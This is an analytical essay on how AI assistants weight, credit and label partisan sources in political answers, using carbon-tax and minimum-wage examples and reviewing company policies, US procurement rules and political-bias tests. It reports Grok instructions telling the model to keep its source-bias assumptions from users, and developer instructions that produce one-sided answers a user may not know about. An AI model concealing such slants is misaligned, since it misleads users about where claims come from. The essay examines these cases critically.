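Suppose someone asks whether the United States should tax carbon emissions, and the assistant has 300 words for the arguments. The economists' percentages come from a 2011 poll by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly surveys prominent economists. *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments* (Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as 90% to 2%. Koehler's figures probably differ because they exclude panel members who did not answer or had no opinion.

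Jiang and colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of Americans in the spring of 2023 about policies that would each reduce emissions by 20%. In their control group of about 900 people, 27% supported a tax on power plants and 14% supported a tax on consumers' electricity. Everyone else was opposed or unsure.

The table applies each rule to these figures. It also uses two invented counts. For due weight, 24 of 40 reliable sources favour the tax. For the last row, a search returns 40 pages, with three times as many from opponents as from supporters.

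| What the assistant counts | Share for the tax | Words for the tax | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides | 1 of 2 | 150 | 150 |
| Reliable sources (invented) | 24 of 40 | 180 | 120 |
| Experts | 93% | 279 | 21 |
| Public, tax on power plants | 27% | 81 | 219 |
| Public, tax on consumers | 14% | 42 | 258 |
| Search results (invented) | 10 of 40 | 75 | 225 |

The case for the tax gets between 42 and 279 words depending on the rule, so the rule matters more than most choices of wording. The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, though, starting with those for the experts.

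The economists said only that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to reduce emissions than policies such as fuel economy standards, and someone can accept that while opposing both. The panel had about 40 members, so the 2% who disagreed must be one person. The dissenting comment in Koehler's experiment came from Edward Lazear of Stanford, who called both approaches ineffective because no carbon tax large enough for the problem was feasible worldwide. An assistant that gave six words to "the other side" would misrepresent Lazear and leave out most opponents of the tax.

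Economists also agree less on related questions. One alternative to a carbon tax is cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Chicago Booth reports that the panel leaned towards the tax over cap-and-trade, but a quarter of its members were uncertain. In another Clark Center poll, 54% agreed that relying on green subsidies instead of full carbon prices would substantially raise costs by encouraging businesses to seek favours, while 15% disagreed and 15% were uncertain.

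Public poll results vary even more with the question. In 2019 the economist Michael Greenstone reported that as many as 67% of Americans might support a carbon tax, depending on how the government used the money. That figure would give the tax 201 words. In April 2026, 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, according to Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). A careless assistant could easily treat that figure as support for a carbon tax, which is a different policy. When AP-NORC (2025) asked about a carbon fee, it gave different respondents different monthly costs for their household, from $1 to $100. That was sensible, because support for a tax means little if people don't know how much it would cost them.

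An assistant that simply summarises what it finds will follow the last row of the table, though few people would defend that row as a principle. The number of pages on each side mostly reflects how much time and money that side spent on publishing. If 20 of the 30 opposing pages repeat one industry report, the opponents have only 11 distinct sources against the supporters' 10. Counting distinct sources would reduce the opponents' share from 225 words to 157.

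The count also depends on who is asking. Tang and colleagues found that search results shift towards the politics of the query, so the same assistant could divide the space between the two sides differently for a supporter and an opponent of the tax. An assistant therefore isn't neutral just because it leaves the balance to the search tool.

### Different rules for facts and values

Every row of the table applies one rule to the whole question, although the question has a factual part and a value part. Jiang and colleagues' survey shows why that is a mistake. Respondents preferred emission standards to taxes, and 70% said electricity bills influenced how they ranked the policies. They believed standards would raise bills less than taxes for the same reduction in emissions. Environmental economists in a separate survey tended to believe the opposite.

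Some of the public's opposition to a carbon tax rests on a factual belief that most of the relevant experts reject. If an assistant gave each side room in proportion to its public support, that belief would get a lot of space and look well founded. A short video explaining how businesses pass taxes on to their customers moved people's beliefs closer to those of economists, which suggests that many people would rather be corrected than have their existing view repeated.

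But 55% of respondents also said that fairness influenced their rankings, and 40% mentioned inequality. These are partly questions of value. Some of the panel raised them too in the Clark Center's *Carbon Taxes II*, which compared a carbon tax with a higher tax on wages. Richard Thaler called the carbon tax great for efficiency but not for progressivity, meaning that it doesn't fall mainly on the rich. Austan Goolsbee noted that the question deliberately left out how the costs would be distributed.

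On the factual part of a policy question, the assistant should give each side room according to the evidence. Expert surveys and reliable sources are two imperfect ways to measure the strength of that evidence. Word counts don't need to match survey percentages. A finding that 93% of economists accept may take 15 words to state, while a good objection from one economist may take 40 to explain. Readers should still come away knowing which view has more support.

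Equal room is the better rule for the value part, at least among positions that many people hold. A view's popularity isn't an argument for it, and dividing the space by poll results makes the majority's reasons look stronger than they are. If popularity matters to the user, the assistant can report it in one sentence. Polls are more useful for showing which concerns an answer has to cover. An answer about carbon taxes that never mentioned household bills would miss what most people care about.

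An assistant that gives each side equal room still has to decide what counts as a side. Some opponents of a carbon tax want stricter standards, others want subsidies for clean energy, and others want no climate policy at all. If each group counted as a side, opponents could get more room just by disagreeing with one another. An assistant can avoid this by organising the part of its answer about values around the questions people disagree on, such as who should pay and how much the present generation owes to later ones. It can then give the main answers to each question. Wikipedia's editors similarly prefer to work disagreements into the main text, because separate sections for and against tend to turn an article into a back-and-forth between the two camps.

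In the carbon tax example, the assistant might spend 110 words on what the tax would do, then 190 on whether the tax would be worthwhile and fair. Supporters and opponents would get about equal space in the second part but not in the first.

Splitting the question requires somebody to decide which parts are matters for experts and which are matters of opinion, and that decision can itself be political. Even the economists' statement about the cheapest way to reduce emissions rests on a choice to compare costs. Experts may also agree partly because they share a political outlook. The Clark Center chose its panel to include economists of different political affiliations, which makes their agreement on the carbon tax more convincing than a similar majority in a politically uniform field. A single rule for the whole question doesn't avoid these problems, because an assistant following it has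 to treat either fairness as a matter for experts or electricity prices as a matter of opinion.

### Who chooses the reliable sources?

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, rejects due weight altogether. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he calls for a return to the neutrality policy he wrote in 2002, which required articles to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and never imply that one was correct. He argues that the current policy makes neutrality depend on first deciding which sources are reliable. People with different worldviews disagree about that, so he thinks editors who rule out some sources in advance have already decided which positions an article will favor. In his view, these are usually the positions of a globalist, academic, secular and progressive establishment.

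Sanger gives the origin of COVID-19 as one example. He says that for the first few years editors refused to allow any suggestion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, although scientists were seriously discussing the possibility by 2021.

Defenders of due weight can reply that every rule needs a filter. Sanger accepts this when he says Wikipedia can't represent every view because there are many cranks. Without a filter for accuracy, an article on vaccines would have to leave open whether they cause autism. People with different politics can at least check a source's record of errors, as Wikipedia's editors do in their public debates about sources.

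This reply is good on facts but poor on values, because a source that often gets facts wrong may still be the best place to find the moral case against a carbon tax as millions of people understand it. Using one list of reliable sources for both means choosing whose values to present by how accurate their sources are. Sanger's 2002 rule works much better for values than for facts, where it would bring back the kind of balance that Jones criticised at the BBC.

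The COVID-19 example also shows that due weight can be slow to adjust when mainstream sources are wrong or too confident. Jones acknowledged the same risk in science reporting. News organisations ignored the Australian researchers who thought bacteria caused stomach ulcers, and the researchers later won a Nobel Prize. An assistant can allow for this by giving a sentence to a minority factual view that has qualified supporters and some evidence. Unlike a printed encyclopedia, it can adjust the balance as soon as the evidence changes.

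A developer could also measure how much the choice of sources matters. The assistant would answer the same question twice, once using its usual sources and once using accurate sources chosen by critics of the usual ones. If the factual part of the answer changed little, Sanger's objection would matter little for that question. If it changed a lot, the assistant should tell users about the disagreement.

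### Covering the range of reasonable views

AI researchers have also asked which views an answer should include. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines "Overton pluralism" as giving the whole range of reasonable responses to a question, however popular each one is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable at a given time. The paper distinguishes this from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Distributional pluralism is similar to dividing the space in an answer according to public support.

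*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures of Overton pluralism. They compare the views in the model's answer with a reference set of views that people support or consider defensible:

coverage = views in both sets ÷ views in the reference set

validity = views in both sets ÷ views in the answer

Suppose people consider five positions on a carbon tax defensible, and an answer presents four, three of which are among the five. Its coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and its validity is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The assistant could raise the answer's coverage by listing every position it could think of, but the answer's validity would fall. An answer with low validity gives space to views that hardly anyone would defend, which is one form of false balance.

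Coverage shows when an answer leaves out a position altogether, which the word counts in the carbon tax table can miss. But neither measure accounts for how much space each position gets. An answer that gave 280 words to the case for a tax and five to each of the other four positions would score 100% on both. By 2026 researchers had built a benchmark for Overton pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presented a method for training models towards it. A developer who used such methods would still need a rule for how much space to give each view.

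The measures also depend on who decides what is reasonable, which is a version of Sanger's objection. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* concedes that defining the window may be difficult. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the people who propose and judge the views affect what the test measures, and it suggests letting the reference set vary between groups. For a policy question, a developer could ask conservatives and progressives separately which positions are defensible, then require answers to cover the value positions on both lists. Factual claims would still need supporting evidence, however many people considered them defensible.

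The slanted models in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues differed in their choice of subjects. An answer about a carbon tax could give both sides 150 words and still favour the opponents if all 300 were about electricity bills, or the supporters if all 300 were about floods. A developer who tests for balance should therefore count the words given to each concern as well as to each side.

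## What do developers and governments require, and how is it tested?

Several companies that build assistants publish rules for political answers, and the US government has rules for the language models it buys. Most of these rules are about whether an answer is balanced rather than how it handles sources. The best-known tests of political bias also focus on balance, so a model can pass them while presenting a lobby group's forecast as fact.

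### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates factual questions from moral ones in a section called "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so the assistant should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

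Most contested policy questions fall under another rule in that section, which covers topics with multiple perspectives. The assistant should describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources (providing citations when appropriate)". It should give the strongest arguments for each view, and give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

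This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, but it combines two measures, acceptance and evidence, that can differ. Almost all the economists in the Clark Center's poll accepted the efficiency case for a carbon tax, while only about a quarter of the public supported one on power plants. The section doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, or what to do when acceptance conflicts with the evidence.

It gives little guidance on crediting sources. The assistant should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source, so it could say "the cap is harsh" only if it attributed the claim. For estimates and forecasts, the only instruction is to credit sources "when appropriate", and the sample answers don't clarify this much. In the one about higher taxes on the wealthy, "some proponents" believe such taxes are fair and "opponents" suggest they could discourage investment,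 but no economist, party or study is named. Wikipedia's editors would object to this, as they do to "many people think", because it doesn't identify who holds the view.

Two rules elsewhere in the document come closer to requiring source labels. One tells the assistant not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant arguably breaks this rule if it knows a forecast comes from a landlords' association and presents it as neutral research. Accidentally dropping the association's name while condensing a report probably doesn't break the rule, because the omission isn't deliberate.

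The other rule is that assistants should not treat text from web pages as instructions. If a campaign group writes on its site that AI systems must call it "independent", the assistant should ignore the instruction. But the rule doesn't stop the assistant from believing a group that simply describes itself as independent.

Users and developers can override OpenAI's objectivity section. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply argues against the policy even though the user may not know about the instruction. A business could presumably use a similar instruction to build an assistant that presents only one side's research, although OpenAI warns that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. The rule is stricter for ChatGPT, where customisation by outside parties must not introduce biases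 or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

OpenAI has since revised the document, with a major update on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Objectivity is still the default, according to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like. In Hagar's experiment, a note that the user was a Republican shifted the models' citations to the right, which suggests that this will be hard to achieve.

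Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 example about taxes has a related weakness, since it could teach a model to mention both sides but not how to handle an estimate that one side disputes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

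### Anthropic, xAI and Google

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). During training, Anthropic rewards responses that reflect these values. It then repeats the instructions on neutrality in the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every conversation on Claude.ai.

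Fortune (2025) reports that the prompt tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". eWeek's *Anthropic* explains that a model passes if it describes a political view accurately enough that people who hold the view would agree with the description. An assistant therefore has good reason to consult partisan sources about their own side's views, but it can pass the test without telling the user whose account it used.

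Anthropic's principle of equal depth differs from OpenAI's rule of proportional attention. If a user asks whether a carbon tax is a cheap way to cut emissions, a model that follows OpenAI's rule should spend most of its answer on the majority view among economists, while a model that applies Anthropic's principle literally would treat the dissent just as fully. Equal depth is better suited to the part of the question that depends on values.

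xAI has addressed media sources directly. The instructions it published for Grok in July 2025 told the model to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. They added that Grok had no need to repeat this to the user. The suspicion is often reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable for a trade association or a campaign. Keeping it from users also defeats much of the purpose, because they can't discount a source for a bias that only the assistant has considered.

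Google says it designed Gemini not to favour any ideology or candidate. This goal applies to the answer as a whole, and several quite different ways of handling sources could meet it.

### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion programmes]" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers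 may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

Because of that last exception, an agency's assistant that prefers certain think tanks looks more acceptable under the order if it openly lists them for the user than if the preference is hidden in a system prompt. The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule. The leftward tilt that Yang and others found in assistants' citations would break it only if somebody built the tilt in on purpose.

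That December, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had to put both principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

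Agencies can also ask for more, and sources come up only in these optional requests. An agency may ask about features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its output came from. It may also ask how the developer's instructions handle incomplete or contradictory information, and request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. For example, the Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its purchasing staff in guidance from May.

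The table compares three of these documents on the three decisions an assistant makes about partisan sources. Anthropic's election statement only summarises the constitution, so its row doesn't cover everything Anthropic asks of Claude.

| Document | Crediting | Describing | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's objectivity section, 2025 | Citations "when appropriate"; subjective terms only with a quotation or specific source | No rule | In proportion to acceptance and evidence |
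| Anthropic's election statement, 2026 | No rule | No rule | Equal depth, engagement and rigour |
| Budget office memo, 2025 | Agencies may ask for features that cite sources | No rule | Neutral and nonpartisan, with no method for dividing space |

### What changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard contract clause for AI. Its March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the two principles. The June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors had to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. It also dropped the reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general. The new wording better follows the symmetry rule for labels, since the earlier wording gave an example from only one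 side.

The June draft also came closer than the other rules to regulating an assistant's choice of sources. Another law firm, Venable (2026), quotes a passage that barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgements through, among other methods, the choice of references for retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, a model answers from documents that somebody has selected or a search has returned. A contractor would probably have broken this rule by connecting a housing assistant only to reports from tenants' unions in order to favour rent caps, but not by using an ordinary web search that happened to return mostly union reports.

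The final clause is much weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the clause takes effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

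The government kept considerable power over vendors, though. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. A vendor that doesn't know what will count as ideological has a reason to make its model cautious about accurate findings that the current administration dislikes. A future administration could create the same pressure in the opposite direction.

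The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In its memo of 20 October, it supplies contract templates for enforcing the two principles and tells purchasing staff that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, Harper reports. All these rules apply to what the government buys, not to how OpenAI or Google answers the public, although a company may prefer to sell everyone much the same model.

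### How the paired-prompt test works

Anthropic tests for political bias by asking a model for the same kind of help from opposite sides. The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a topic and a task and writes two opposing prompts. In eWeek's example, one asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare.
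2. The model answers each prompt.
3. A second language model compares the two answers for qualities such as depth, clarity and tone. It also checks whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives and whether the model refused either request.
4. The evaluator combines the ratings into an even-handedness score.

Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* reports that the full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. That is an average of nine pairs per topic. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* says the tasks represent common ways people might ask Claude for help. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score poorly.

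In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. The one-point differences could easily be due to chance, but Llama 4's gap is too large for that.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. So a model's score can depend on the grader's standard of fairness, even when the prompts are the same. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure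 bot bias* (2025) notes.

### Three other tests

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grading model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. According to Axios, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its previous models. This design is better suited than Anthropic's paired prompts to detecting a model that answers calm questions fairly but adopts an angry user's politics.

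Both companies use a model as the judge. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead had 10,007 Americans rate the slant of 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant and Google's among the weakest. Perceived slant matters to any company that wants both parties' voters to trust its product, but it is not the same as inaccuracy, because a correct answer will seem slanted to some readers if one side is right about a factual question.

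In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six models political questions, limited answers to 30 words, and classified each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, offered only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

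Every percentage is consistent with a set of 30 questions, where each answer would account for just over three percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 (43% exclusively left-leaning) and Grok 4.3 (40%) would then differ by a single answer, which is too little to rank them.

### Why a company can do well on one and badly on another

The table sets the paired-prompt scores beside the *Post*'s results. The model versions differ, because the tests took place months apart.

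| Company | Even-handedness in paired prompts | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the *Post*'s test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Opus 4.7) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns. This is weak evidence that the tests measure something in common, since four companies would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24. But the second column suggests that Anthropic and xAI are not close to solving the problem, although they appear to be in the first.

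Most of the conflict between these results comes from differences in the tasks given to the model. In the prompt pairs about the Affordable Care Act, the user has already chosen a side, and the test measures whether the model serves users on both sides equally well. In the *Post*'s test, the model chooses what to argue. Suppose a model can write equally good essays for and against rent caps but recommends a cap whenever someone asks for its view. It would get a perfect score for the essays and a one-sided result for the direct question, and both would be accurate.

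The word limit probably makes the *Post*'s results more extreme, because a model that would normally give each side its own paragraph may never reach the second. The limit can't explain everything, because Gemini worked under it too. A 19-word sentence can cover both sides: "A cap protects sitting tenants from sudden increases, but it may discourage building and leave newcomers with fewer homes." But the limit leaves no room to say who expects less building and how good their evidence is. The *Post*'s results are therefore informative about a model's initial tendency, but a poor guide to the long, sourced answers that people get when an assistant searches the web.

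The tests also differ in what they count as a fault. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model might have good reason to leave them out. This objection is fair for some questions but not for the death penalty. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Informed people disagree about whether the state should execute murderers, and an answer that gives only one side's reasons is incomplete. Tests that use paired prompts can err in the opposite direction, because when the evidence is lopsided, a model must sound as confident arguing the weaker case as the stronger one to earn full marks.

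### None of these tests scores sources

The four tests grade an answer's arguments, tone and slant. None measures whether the model credited a claim to the right organisation or told the reader what that organisation wanted. A model could write two equally detailed essays about a rent cap, one repeating the landlords' forecast as fact and the other repeating the union's. The pair would look even-handed, but readers of either essay would be misinformed about where its numbers came from.

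Anthropic's one check involving sources measured how often Claude searched the web when asked about the US midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The models usually looked for current information, but the check didn't measure which pages they chose or how they described them. In audits of citations, NewsGuard counted how often chatbots flagged disguised sites, and the EBU's journalists judged whether sources supported the answers, but neither audit tested whether assistants apply the same standard to both political sides.

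### What a source-handling test could count

Testing how an assistant handles sources requires questions for which the correct attributions are known in advance. The simplest way to get them is to give the assistant a fixed packet of pages. For a question about a rent cap, the packet might contain a census table, the text of the law, a university study, a landlords' forecast, a tenants' union survey, and a newspaper article that quotes the landlords. Before the test, people with different politics mark which claims need in-text attribution and to whom, and drop any claim they can't agree on.

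Crediting has to count two errors, because an assistant can avoid one by committing the other. A workable score is

crediting score = share of claims needing credit that get the right one − share of uncontested facts credited to an advocate.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims. Four need to be attributed to their sources: the landlords' forecast, their estimate of homes lost, the union's survey result and the mayor's opinion that the cap is fair. The other six are uncontested facts that also appear on the landlords' or the union's pages.

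| Assistant's habit | Needed credits given | Unneeded credits given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Credits every claim to whoever's page it was on | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Credits selectively, with two mistakes | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 58 |

The final score is 75% minus 17%, or 58%. An assistant that stated everything as fact would rightly get zero, as would one that attributed everything to a source. If the assistant attributes the landlords' forecast to the newspaper, the claim counts as lacking correct attribution.

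A test of how an assistant describes sources would count how often it mentions a source's stake when that stake bears on the claim, and compare the rates for the two sides. If the assistant did this for 18 of 20 business groups (90%) but only 11 of 20 unions with an equally direct interest (55%), the result to report would be the 35-point gap, which an average of 73% would not show. Some of the groups should be invented, with their funding explained on a separate page, to test whether the assistant looks for information it doesn't already have.

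Weighting is harder to score, since a good answer doesn't divide its words by formula. But a tester can easily check whether repetition affects it by running the same question twice, adding five pages to the second run that merely repeat the landlords' forecast. The evidence hasn't changed, so the landlords' share of the answer shouldn't either. If it rises from 40% to 55%, repetition alone has added 15 percentage points. The tester can also ask readers which factual finding has more support and count how many get it right.

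The three results should stay separate, because careful attribution could offset slanted labels in a single total. The test also needs a fair number of claims. With 100 claims that need attribution and a true attribution rate of 75%, chance alone would typically move the result by up to eight or nine points either way, and by more if mistakes cluster in the same answers.

Using a language model as the grader would save a lot of time, but the grades could be biased. Dai and colleagues showed that models favour some outlets' names over others, so a grader might penalise a missing credit less when it favours the source. The tester can replace the names with codes before grading credits and have people judge the descriptions, where the names matter. Fixed packets also leave out the search step, so the tester would have to repeat some questions on the open web and have people trace the claims.

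The budget office's memo already lets a federal agency request a vendor's bias evaluations and the methods behind them.

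## What does a well-sourced answer look like in practice?

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. A 2025 bill would raise it to $17 by 2030. News 12's *$25 an hour?* (2026) describes a newer bill that would raise it to $25 by 2032 and give small employers until 2040. Someone who asks an assistant "Should the federal minimum wage be raised?" is asking partly about the effects on jobs, pay and poverty, and partly about who should pay for higher wages. A search turns up an official estimate, a divided academic literature and two opposed institutes with the same initials.

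### The official estimate

The latest full official estimate is the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), which examined raising the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour by July 2029. The office expected 8.9 million workers to earn less than that in 2029 without the increase. With it, most of them would get a raise, but some would lose their jobs. On average, its simulations showed 0.7 million fewer people employed and 0.4 million fewer in poverty.

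The job figure is very uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's median estimate was a loss of 0.5 million jobs. The office saw a one-third chance of a loss between 0.5 and 1.4 million and a one-third chance of a loss between zero and 0.5 million. The remaining third covers both larger losses and a gain in employment. Part of the uncertainty comes from conflicting research. According to the office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, many studies find little or no effect on jobs and many others find substantial losses.

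The estimate is also getting old, since it assumed the first increase would come in July 2024. But it is still the best starting point, and advocates on both sides quote the office's work. Restaurant Business reported that when the office analysed a $15 minimum wage, each side said the results proved it right.

### Two institutes called EPI

The Economic Policy Institute, which supports a higher minimum wage, estimates in *What does the Raise the Wage Act of 2025 do?* that the bill's $17 minimum would raise pay for 22.2 million workers. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats give the figure as "roughly 22 million" in their *Raise the Wage Act of 2025 Fact Sheet*. That is presumably the same estimate, so an assistant shouldn't count it as a second source.

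The Congressional Budget Office's figures add up to only 18.6 million, made up of the 8.9 million below $17 and another 9.7 million slightly above it. The two organisations define "slightly above" differently. The institute includes everyone who earns up to 115% of the new minimum, or $19.55, and assumes they would all get a raise. The office uses

upper limit = new minimum + (new minimum − old minimum) ÷ 2,

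which gives $21.88 in a state where the minimum is $7.25 but only $18 in a state that already requires $15. It also expects only some of these workers to gain.

The Economic Policy Institute reports in *Describing EPI* that foundations provided 78% of its funding in 2024 and unions 12%, and it says openly that it wants to "drive progressive policy change". Its *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* proposes a minimum wage of two-thirds of the median wage and says decades of research find "little to no employment loss" from ambitious increases. The Congressional Budget Office's account of the same research is much less one-sided.

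The Employment Policies Institute opposes minimum wage increases. In a letter to supporters, it says its founders believed "an aggressive think tank was needed to debunk manipulative studies from wage activists". On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Employment Policies Institute*, is much blander and says the institute sponsors "nonpartisan research".

WITF (2026), a public broadcaster in Pennsylvania, reports from the institute's tax filing that the institute spent about $816,000 in 2024. Nearly $652,000 of that went to Berman and Company, a public relations firm whose owner is also the institute's president. WITF puts this at roughly 85% of spending, but its figures give 80%, so an assistant should check the percentage before repeating it. The institute replied that it has an independent board, is managed by the firm, and doesn't disclose individual donors. Truthout, a progressive site, ran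 the same article under the title *A Shady Nonprofit Pushes Back on Pennsylvania's Proposed Minimum Wage Hike*, so an assistant can cite WITF's version to give the same facts without "shady" in the headline.

The evidence of restaurant funding is older. A 2013 Common Dreams opinion article critical of the institute quotes a *Washington Post* note that the institute "receives funding from restaurants, among other sources". An assistant can say that the institute has taken money from restaurants, but not that they pay for most of its work today. InfluenceWatch, a directory run by a conservative research group, used tax filings to identify large donations from foundations, including $300,000 from the Searle Freedom Trust in 2019.

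Directories are a poor source of labels for these two groups. InfluenceWatch's *The Employment Policies Institute (EPI)* calls the group that opposes a higher minimum wage a "right-leaning research organization", while InfluenceWatch's *Economic Policy Institute (EPI)* calls the group that supports one a "Left-Wing Think Tank". *Employment Policies Institute*, from the progressive directory SourceWatch, calls the opponent a "front group". The symmetry rule for labels suggests describing both institutes by their funding and their position on the minimum wage.

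### Many pages, few sources

*Democrats' Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable* (O'Neil, August 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports the Employment Policies Institute's forecast that a $25 minimum wage would eliminate 5 million jobs. It describes the institute only as "a nonprofit group that studies labor and wage policy". The institute's work also appears where readers might not expect it. NTD's *New Bill Would Push Federal Minimum Wage to $25* quotes MinimumWage.com, one of the institute's projects. Fox News quotes the institute's research director and abbreviates the institute's name to "EPI".

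The libertarian Cato Institute's *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth* cites a poll by the Employment Policies Institute in which nearly three-quarters of economists opposed a $15 federal minimum. *Minimum Wage 2026*, from the Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market think tank in Pennsylvania, cites a survey of economists and a job forecast, both from the Employment Policies Institute. Much of the evidence on these five pages therefore comes from one group, and an assistant should count it once.

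Academic work needs the same check. Neumark and Wohl (2026), in *Do Minimum Wages Help Workers in Poor and Low-Income Families?*, found harmful effects on low-wage workers in poor and low-income families. The Washington Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds* reports that the effects include shorter hours and lower incomes. Neumark and Kala (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Race Disparities*, found no evidence that higher minimums narrow racial wage gaps. *The Minimum Wage and Inequality Between Groups* predicts that the gaps will narrow because Black and Hispanic workers are more likely to earn close to the minimum.

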